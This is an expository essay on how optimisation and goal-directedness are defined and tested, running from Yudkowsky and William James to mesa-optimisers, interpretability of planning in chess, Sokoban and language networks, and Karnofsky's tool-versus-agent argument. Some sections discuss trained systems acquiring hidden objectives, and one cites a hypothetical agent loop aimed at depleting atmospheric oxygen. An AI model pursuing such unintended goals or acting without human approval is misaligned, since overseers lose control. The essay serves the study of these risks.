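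Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he did not intend the number of bits to measure it alone. Each added word excludes something that would count as intelligent if only the bits mattered. Without "efficient", the best method is usually to try every possibility, however long that takes, as a commenter on his earlier post *Optimization* noted. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. He calls natural selection stupid by human standards because, although it produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, it needed a global ecosystem and an immense amount of time to do so.

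"Cross-domain" excludes systems like the route planner and the chess program, which can be both powerful and efficient at a single task. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Yudkowsky gave no formula for the cross-domain part. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) uses the name "optimization power" for a definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That definition includes breadth, so "optimization power" can refer either to a measure that includes breadth or to one that doesn't.

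### Roads, trains and taxis

The 2025 supplement says that there is still no mature formal theory of generality, but that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm could master Go, chess and Atari games, but it could not do everyday tasks such as fetching milk.

Suppose a travel planner is comparing ways to get to a meeting. Driving takes 50 minutes. A train takes 25 but stops half an hour's walk away, and a taxi covers that last stretch in 8 minutes for £12. A planner that can book taxis may combine the train with the taxi, even though nobody wrote that plan down for it. Its designers first have to decide how to compare money with time. If they count a pound as one minute, the combination totals 45 minutes and the program recommends it. If they count a pound as two minutes, the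 total is 57 and the program recommends driving.

The planner is still a fixed-method program, although this plan may seem cross-domain because it links a railway timetable, a payment and a stranger's willingness to drive. The program stores the taxi as a connection with a duration and a price, just as the road planner stored its bridge. It cannot predict whether a driver would come sooner for a larger tip, and its options do not include asking a colleague for a lift. It has more options than a planner limited to roads, but it can only put together journeys.

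Arbital's notes on *Rich domain* define a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, if people cannot search all of its best strategies and cannot easily place firm limits on what might happen in it. This suggests a more useful test than counting the fields that a plan touches. The notes rank noughts and crosses played in the real world as richer than the abstract game of Go, even though Go has vastly more positions. Go's rules limit what a player can do, while two physical players with a sheet of paper can also cheat, argue or leave.

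Adding trains and a taxi button changes little by this test. There may be too many journeys for anyone to check, but the designers can still guarantee that every plan consists of rides and walks. They lose that guarantee if they replace the button with a general ability to write messages and spend money, and give the planner a world model good enough to predict how people will respond. The planner could then offer the taxi driver a bonus, or persuade the other attendees to move the meeting closer.

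Systems cannot always be ranked by breadth. A planner that can consider everything another can, and more, is clearly broader. But a planner for all the roads of a continent and a planner for the roads, trains and taxis of one city each have options that the other lacks, so there is no obvious way to rank them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the similar habit of arranging AI systems in a line from narrow through human-level to superintelligent.

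A continuum can still contain large gaps. Humans can learn many more fields than chimpanzees, and *General intelligence* warns against dismissing this difference just because no mind can solve every problem. The supplement recommends judging a system's generality by how much it can learn, not how much it already knows. Even if designers added many more kinds of transport to the travel planner, such as ferries and bicycles, a person would still have to add the next one.

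## Behavioural tests: the same result by different routes

An observer who cannot look inside a system can still block its usual way to a result and watch whether it gets there by another. The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), used this test to tell minds from mindless matter. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round the edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James wrote that with Romeo "it is the end which is fixed", whereas the filings have a fixed path, which reaches the magnet only if nothing is in the way.

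James's second example involves a harder kind of detour. Air bubbles released at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If an upside-down jar full of water is in their way, they rise into it and stay under its closed end. A frog in the same position also swims straight up and hits the glass. It then explores, and eventually swims back down, away from the air it needs, and out under the rim. Something that always moves toward its goal could not do this.

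James also described an experiment that is harder to interpret. If a physiologist puts acid on the knee of a frog with no brain, the foot on the same side wipes it off. If the physiologist has removed that foot, the stump moves uselessly, but many frogs then pause and wipe the knee with the other foot. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that even the spinal cord acts for a purpose. James left that question open and compared the regularity of such movements to that of a jumping-jack. The cord might contain two reflexes, the second of which starts if the irritation continues. The frog's second method would then have been in place before the first one failed.

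Getting past one obstacle is weak evidence that a system can find new methods. The evidence is stronger if the system gets past many different obstacles, and strongest if its responses could not have evolved or been designed in advance.

### Steering by the remaining error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed an account of purpose that covers both animals and machines. According to Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

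"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. The paper concedes that this is vague and relies on examples to clarify it. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A gun can serve a purpose, but people can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose built in.

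The torpedo corrects its course by negative feedback, as the controller in the diamond reactor corrects the temperature. If each correction overshoots by more than the last, the torpedo swings more and more widely and misses its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

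On this account, a system can have a purpose without predicting anything. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. The account counts all three as purposeful, but a consequentialist in Arbital's sense has to make predictions. The account also has trouble with goals that send no signals. A woman may search her whole house for keys that she left at the office, and no signal from the keys guides her search.

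Philosophers later described the pattern of success without tying it to one mechanism. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Richard Braithwaite used *plasticity* for the ability to reach a goal in a variety of circumstances, by different routes if necessary. Ernest Nagel paired plasticity with *persistence*, meaning that the system compensates for disturbances. The woman's search is plastic because she could start upstairs or downstairs, and persistent because she moves a chair out of her way and carries on.

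### Making the result worthless

James's test keeps the goal the same and blocks the route. In *outcome devaluation* experiments, psychologists who study animal learning leave the route open and make the result worthless to the animal. They do this to find out whether the animal acts out of habit or because it expects a result it wants. The two look the same while the animal still wants the result.

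Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of what they did. With the lever unavailable, the experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the first food and others ill after they ate the second. Each group came to avoid the food that had preceded its illness. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered any food, so the rats could not learn from new experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats that had learned to avoid the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food.

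Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever produced this food with what they had since learned, that the food was no longer worth having. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that this happened after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, when the rats kept pressing as if from habit.

In the notation for a complete search, the experimenters changed U and kept M and A the same. A route planner passes this test easily. If a user asks for the cheapest route instead of the shortest, the planner recalculates and may return a different one. A table of stored shortest routes fails, although it gave the same answers as the planner before the switch.

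### A small target and a wide range of starting points

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) applies the idea of recovery to whole physical systems, without first separating an agent from the things it acts on. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. He calls the larger set the *basin of attraction*.

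His examples include a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If somebody removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house. On a billiard table, by contrast, moving one ball while the others are bouncing around will probably change where they all come to rest.

Flint also describes a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts one-thousandth of the slope from x. From a starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. If somebody changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimate gradually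 falls to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a variable they were using. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, though, since he allows any starting number and the same code goes to −1.414 from −1.

Yudkowsky's measure in bits depends on how unlikely the final result was, whereas Flint's criterion is recovery. Flint asks how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. He also asks how easily somebody could give the system a new target. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase somewhere else, but making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all of its cells. Flint's definition does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target set must be, so borderline cases remain unsettled.

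### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can head left or right, but the squares are icy, and it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. The same calculation gives the best choice when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

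| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads right | Chance if it heads left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

An agent would change direction in the second and third cases, once it had enough trials to discover the new conditions. A mouse that always heads right would look just like an agent to someone who watched only the first case.

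The method can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it had cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

Most programs trained by trial and error fail this test because they stop learning when training ends. If the effects of their actions later change, their policies stay the same. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program.

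### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Two of that paper's authors later helped to develop a measure that gives a score instead of a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing:

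MEG = average log-probability of the system's actions under the best goal-based prediction − average log-probability under random guessing

A system can pursue a goal well or badly, so the method considers every possible level of success. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves that level, to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and competence. It then keeps the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.

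In the simplest example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can see it, and there is no ice. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the goal-based prediction has the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. Setting β to ln 2 gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average log-probability of its actions is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

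They also tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the program off course. Programs that played perfectly scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when it covered three squares and 18.9 when it covered four. Success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at the goal if many different behaviours would succeed. When the researchers used their algorithm to search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the average scores stayed between 32 and 36. The programs always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the full goal did.

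The maximum MEG score grows with the number of decisions. With logarithms to base 2, the planner that found the one shortest route through 40 junctions scores 40 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure, so MEG does not measure breadth either.

### A ball, a thermostat and a route planner

These tests disagree about some very simple systems.

| Test | Ball in a bowl | Temperature controller | Route planner |
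|---|---|---|---|
| Gets round a barrier | No. It stops against the barrier. | No. It can only change the heater's power. | Yes, if the map shows the closure and another road. |
| Uses feedback to correct errors | No. Nothing measures an error. | Yes. | Not while it calculates a route, but a navigation device that recalculates after a wrong turn does. |
| Returns to its target after a disturbance | Yes, from anywhere in the bowl. | Roughly, within the heater's range. | The navigation device, car and driver together do. |
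| Acts differently if its actions have different effects | No. | No, unless its engineers count as part of it. | It depends on how the observer treats the map. |
| Behaves as a goal predicts | Yes. | Yes. | Yes. |

The ball is a difficult case because few people think it has a goal. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization" and notes that most definitions include them, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system, since it can recover from a push but a barrier on the slope stops it. If a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom is added, the system can recover from more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

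Nagel wanted to exclude cases like the ball altogether, so he required that the variables that work together to reach the goal be independent of each other. The ball's distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back, so the two cannot vary separately. But in the controller, an engineer could have linked power to temperature in any way, including one that made the stage overheat.

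MEG makes no such exception. Suppose an observer records which side of the bottom the ball starts on, which way it first rolls and whether that brings it closer to the bottom. The ball always rolls towards the bottom, so the hypothesis that its goal is to reach the bottom predicts every roll, and the ball scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The law of gravity predicts the rolls just as well without mentioning a goal.

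The controller fails if somebody replaces its heater with a cooler. When the stage is too cold, the controller adds power, which now cools the stage further, so the gap between the actual and target temperatures keeps growing. An engineer who knew about the change would have reversed the rule. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues don't consider a thermostat an agent on its own, but they do consider a thermostat together with the process that designed it to be one.

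Whether the planner is an agent depends on how the observer chooses to describe it. When a map-maker closes the road C–B, the planner switches from A–C–B to A–D–B. If the closure counts as a change in what the planner's actions would achieve, which it learns about from the map, the planner has adapted. But if the map counts as an ordinary input, the planner's rule for turning maps into routes has not changed. This is why MacDermott and colleagues criticise the earlier definition, which can give different results for two descriptions of essentially the same causal model.

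The planner's algorithm also shows that searching for the best result and recovering from disturbances are separate abilities. If someone changes C's provisional distance from 4 to 9 while the program is running, it calculates a distance of 9 + 5 = 14 to B through C and keeps the 11 it found through D. It then returns the route through D, although the route through C is only 4 + 5 = 9. Unlike the square-root program, it never corrects the mistake.

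### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general difficulty in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He was responding to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will act as if it maximises expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals. Shah replied that every system acts as if it maximises some utility function. For any system, one can define a function that gives 1 to every history of the world in which the system does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches maximises the function defined this way for it, so maximising some utility function cannot be what makes a system goal-directed. Shah allowed that AI systems could have goals, but denied that this argument shows they must.

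MEG has the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score if the candidate goals can refer to its own actions. They conclude that scoring a language model by the text it produces would not be very insightful. They therefore consider only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

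A real goal is usually much shorter than a list of the behaviour it explains. If a robot twitches 1,000 times in no particular pattern, a utility function that fits its behaviour has to specify all 1,000 twitches, and it still doesn't predict what the robot would do if somebody pushed it. Dijkstra's map of 64 cities has 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations of start and destination. Together with the map, the objective "shortest total length" predicts the length of a route planner's route for every combination, and it still does so after a road closes.

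A short description of behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent, however. "It keeps water from flowing" compactly describes the rock in the pipe. Kenton and colleagues make this objection to an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which identifies agents by how far an objective compresses the description of their behaviour. They add that a single choice between left and right is already too short to compress. The description of the rock also fails to predict that water will flow past it if the pipe is widened.

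Saying that a system has a goal is therefore useful because it lets us predict which obstacles the system will overcome. The temperature controller, for example, overcomes cold coolant but not an empty methane cylinder. Soares has used "wanting" in a similar, behaviourist sense. Researchers now test AI agents by making the intended method fail. When a system overcomes an obstacle, the observer still has to find out whether it worked out its response or looked it up.

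On a small enough problem, behavioural tests can't distinguish a program that calculates its answers from one that looks them up. The map with four roads has only 16 combinations of open and closed roads. A programmer could store the best route from A to B for each, and the program would always match Dijkstra's algorithm. With 100 roads, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to store. A program that gives the right answer for any of them must be calculating at least some of its routes.

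## Structural tests: whether there is a search inside

Two programs can always give the same answers even if one compares routes and the other reads them from a list. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly "according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Because this definition depends on the algorithm being run, a system's answers alone don't show whether it is an optimiser.

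A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't compare ways of doing so. The optimiser is its designer, who considered possible lids and chose one that would hold water. Most neural networks that label images are similar. A training algorithm searches for settings that produce few errors, and the finished network generally just applies them.

The route planner meets the definition because it compares routes by their length, so a fixed-method program can be an optimiser in this sense.

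Search matters more in trained systems because training can produce a search that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained system with its own search a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective is whatever training happened to produce. Suppose training rewards a program for reaching doors in mazes, and every door is red. The program may come to search for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

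### Bottle lids and livers

The bottle cap example comes from a conversation between the researchers Abram Demski and Daniel Filan. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan worried that programmers might deploy a trained controller without realising it contained an optimiser. He wanted a definition that people could check against the code before running it.

Filan argued against a common type of definition, which says that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. A lid passes this test, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. One could reply that "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the lid more simply than any goal does, so Filan added a second example, his liver, which passes the test for optimising his bank balance because he would die without it and stop earning. The liver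 is too complicated for a short physical description, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine what else it could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance, because its function is to break down toxins and make proteins.

A reader replied that lids and livers are at least "downstream" of real optimisers. Filan answered that, by the reader's definition, the Earth's crust would be downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and suggested that it differs from an ordinary cap because it would stay on in far more circumstances, which is again a test of behaviour, close to Flint's.

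The definition also fails in the other direction, as Filan later realised in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In a Frankfurt case, which philosophers use in debates about moral responsibility, a person chooses to do something that would have happened whatever they chose. A similar case for optimisation might be a car with two navigation devices, the second of which takes over if the first fails. The first device searches for the shortest route and finds it, but the definition doesn't count this as optimising, because the journey would have been just as short without that device.

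Filan thought a better definition should refer to a system's internal workings. For example, he counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can see that each step improves its objective a little. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition. They assume that a system that performs a search will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

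### Selection and control

Demski agreed that bottle caps are no cause for concern, but he objected that the 2019 definition also excludes much more capable systems. In *Selection vs Control*, he divides optimisation into two types. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best, and only the final output matters. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single course of action and adjusts it along the way. Each of its choices has real effects and changes what it can do next.

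The route planner performs selection, since it compares routes before anyone drives. The temperature controller in the diamond reactor performs control, because it can't run the heater at one power for an hour, inspect the diamond and then undo the heating.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power works better for the planner than for the controller. The planner's options are all on the map, so an observer can count how many are as good as the one it returned. The controller produces only one history of temperatures, so to score it somebody has to decide which other histories could have happened. Demski sees no objective way to do that.

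Hubinger and colleagues count only selection, so their definition leaves out thermostats, and also plants, which Demski compares to very complex thermostats. A guided missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target, but if it steers by a formula instead of comparing plans, it has no goal in their sense. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents before they contain a search. He also warns that a system without a search could still push powerfully towards a bad result, though not by explicitly planning a betrayal.

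Many systems combine the two types. In a real game, a chess program is a controller, since it can't take back a move, but it selects each move by searching. A navigation device that recalculates after a wrong turn works the same way. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. But the search can only be as good as the system's model of the world. A commenter on his post noted that a system with a wrong model may search for the best plan without optimising anything in its surroundings, as a route planner does when its map doesn't show a landslide.

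Demski considered several ways to distinguish selection from control, but he found exceptions to each and did not regard the matter as settled. He also suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system, in which case a chess program should be analysed in both ways.

### A table of stored answers

Suppose a programmer runs Dijkstra's algorithm once for every pair of start and destination on the map with four roads, then stores the next town on each route and deletes everything else.

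| Current town | Going to A | Going to B | Going to C | Going to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | C | C | D |
| B | C | – | C | D |
| C | A | B | – | A |
| D | A | B | A | – |

A driver going from A to B looks up the first row and drives to C, then looks up the third row and drives to B. The planner gives the same route, and the table matches it on the other 11 journeys too. But the table contains no road lengths, and using it doesn't involve comparing routes. Hubinger and colleagues write that a model that learns a separate answer for every input "will never be a mesa-optimizer". Like the bottle cap, the table is the product of a search that finished earlier.

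When the road C–B closes and a map-maker enters the closure, the planner switches to A–D–B, but the table still sends the driver to C and then onto the closed road. Correcting only the entry at C makes the car go back and forth between A and C forever, because the best way from C to B is now through A, where the table still sends the driver to C. Four of the 12 entries have to change together, and the table has no procedure for working out which four.

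The programmer could avoid this by storing a separate table for each combination of open and closed roads, though that is feasible only on a small map, and the program would still contain no search.

Internet routers use both a stored table and a search. A router forwards data by looking up the destination in a table of next stops, which is much faster than calculating a route each time. In many networks, the routers also share a map of the connections between them. When a connection fails, each router runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the updated map to find the shortest paths, then rewrites its table. The part that forwards data contains no search, but the router as a whole does, so whether the system is an optimiser depends on which parts the observer includes in it.

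### Why training might produce a search

A training algorithm can put its effort into good stored responses or into a search that works out responses later. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when the second is the better investment. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation power, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a completely different response. Building a search that contributes x bits in each situation uses up f(x) bits of training. Training divides the rest among the N situations, so the total for each one is

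total bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, stored responses alone give each situation 50 bits, and adding the best possible search raises that only to 50.5. With 100 situations, stored responses alone give each situation 1 bit. If all the training goes into a 10-bit search instead, each situation gets 10 bits, because the system can use the same search every time.

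Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They argue separately that directions listing every turn in a long maze may take more space than a program that can solve any maze. If training favours short programs, it might produce a general maze-solver even when it uses only one maze. A penalty on running time would instead favour stored answers.

### Searching for some things but not others

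A system can use search for particular tasks without choosing everything it does that way. A person driving to work, for example, may compare several routes but make nearly all of their movements out of habit. The 2019 definition doesn't specify how much of a system's behaviour has to come from its search.

*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* argues that *total* optimisation of everything a system does for one objective in the real world would take more computation than the laws of physics allow. With ten options at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible plans, and a real day has far more than 30 steps. A system could ignore most of them, but then it would need rules of thumb to decide which ones.

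Evolution looks like an exception because it seems to optimise whole organisms for passing on their genes. The post suggests this may be because the outer process that selects organisms or trained programs works through actual consequences, whereas a creature has to choose before it knows the outcome. Finding a search inside a system therefore doesn't show when the system uses it or how much of its behaviour depends on it.

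### Looking ahead in a chess network

Programmers can read the search in a route planner's code, but a trained neural network consists of millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so researchers have to work out what they do. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search. They removed the search and examined the network alone, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass through 15 layers of calculation. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

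Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move before choosing the knight's, so the researchers looked for signs of that move on h4.

Their first test was *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle again and replaced its internal values for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the correct move in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Replacing the values for the third move's destination square at layer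 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, was 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple program, called a *probe*, to read the third move's destination from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings.

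This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But a search has to compare options, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether a network compares lines of play. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it were weighing the two. In longer puzzles, he found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move of the line, counting both sides' moves, though the signal for that move was weak. Cruz acknowledges that he can't definitively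 distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the correct solution but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead remained in these "forgotten" puzzles, where the third move could be predicted using probes with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

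Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They adjusted the values at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Predicting the network's move from its look-ahead alone would have failed on every forgotten puzzle.

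### Planning where to push boxes

Researchers have described the planning process in more detail in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by trial and error, with no model of the game built in. They would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

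The researchers trained small probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read the network's internal values did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch the network build these paths. In one level, it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Altering these internal plans also changed what the network did.

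In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board, and 59 of them hold planned paths. High values in a "right" channel, for example, mark squares from which a box or the player will move right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Conflicting paths also suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

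Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%. The researchers also used what they had learned to improve the network, which had trained on boards 10 squares wide. When they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a level 40 squares wide.

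Of all these networks, this one comes closest to the 2019 definition, because it builds alternative paths, rejects those that fail and keeps one. It is less clear whether it ranks them by an "explicitly represented" objective. Its memory marks the targets, but the paths compete by signal strength, and a strict reader might want a score for each plan. The search is also very narrow, since every plan consists of steps in four directions.

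### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) uses rhyming couplets to test whether a language model, which produces text one piece at a time, looks further ahead than the next word. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". Internal features that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

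The model had therefore picked a final word in advance and written towards it, with at least one alternative available. That is a form of working backwards from a goal, but the goal is only a few words away. The experiment doesn't show whether the model compared complete lines before choosing one, or whether it plans similarly when it isn't writing verse.

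## Reporting a plan and carrying it out

Once a program has found a plan, it can either show the plan to a person or carry it out. The route planner prints a list of towns, while the controller in the diamond reactor changes the heater's power without a person's approval. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) argued that even very advanced AI could be much safer if it showed people its plans instead of carrying them out. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.

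He objected that the institute had neglected the distinction between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both calculate which action would score best by some measure. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and some good alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the user change the settings and try again. He thought most software could work this way. IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each.

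Karnofsky valued tools mainly because people can test them. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on an all-powerful agent it believed to be friendly, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the reasoning. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. With a tool, people could read the proposed plan, adjust the program and run it again before anyone acted on a plan.

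### A loop that ends in a report

Karnofsky had written the idea out as code a year earlier, in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Their exchange appears in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). With the names simplified, the program is:

```
score = scoring rule built from the user's request
best = nothing yet
for each action in the list of possible actions:
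    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

Suppose a user of the four-town map asks for the shortest way from A to B. The program turns the request into a scoring rule in which fewer miles are better. It evaluates the route A–D–B, predicts 11 miles and stores the route as the best so far. It then evaluates A–C–B, predicts 9 miles and stores that route instead. When it has no more routes to try, it reports A–C–B.

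If a programmer changes the last line to `execute(best)` and connects the program to a car's steering and pedals, it drives to B. The program still picks the option with the best predicted result. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to make this change by adding a "master function", a main loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for an action and then carries it out. His example was a loop that requests the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body.

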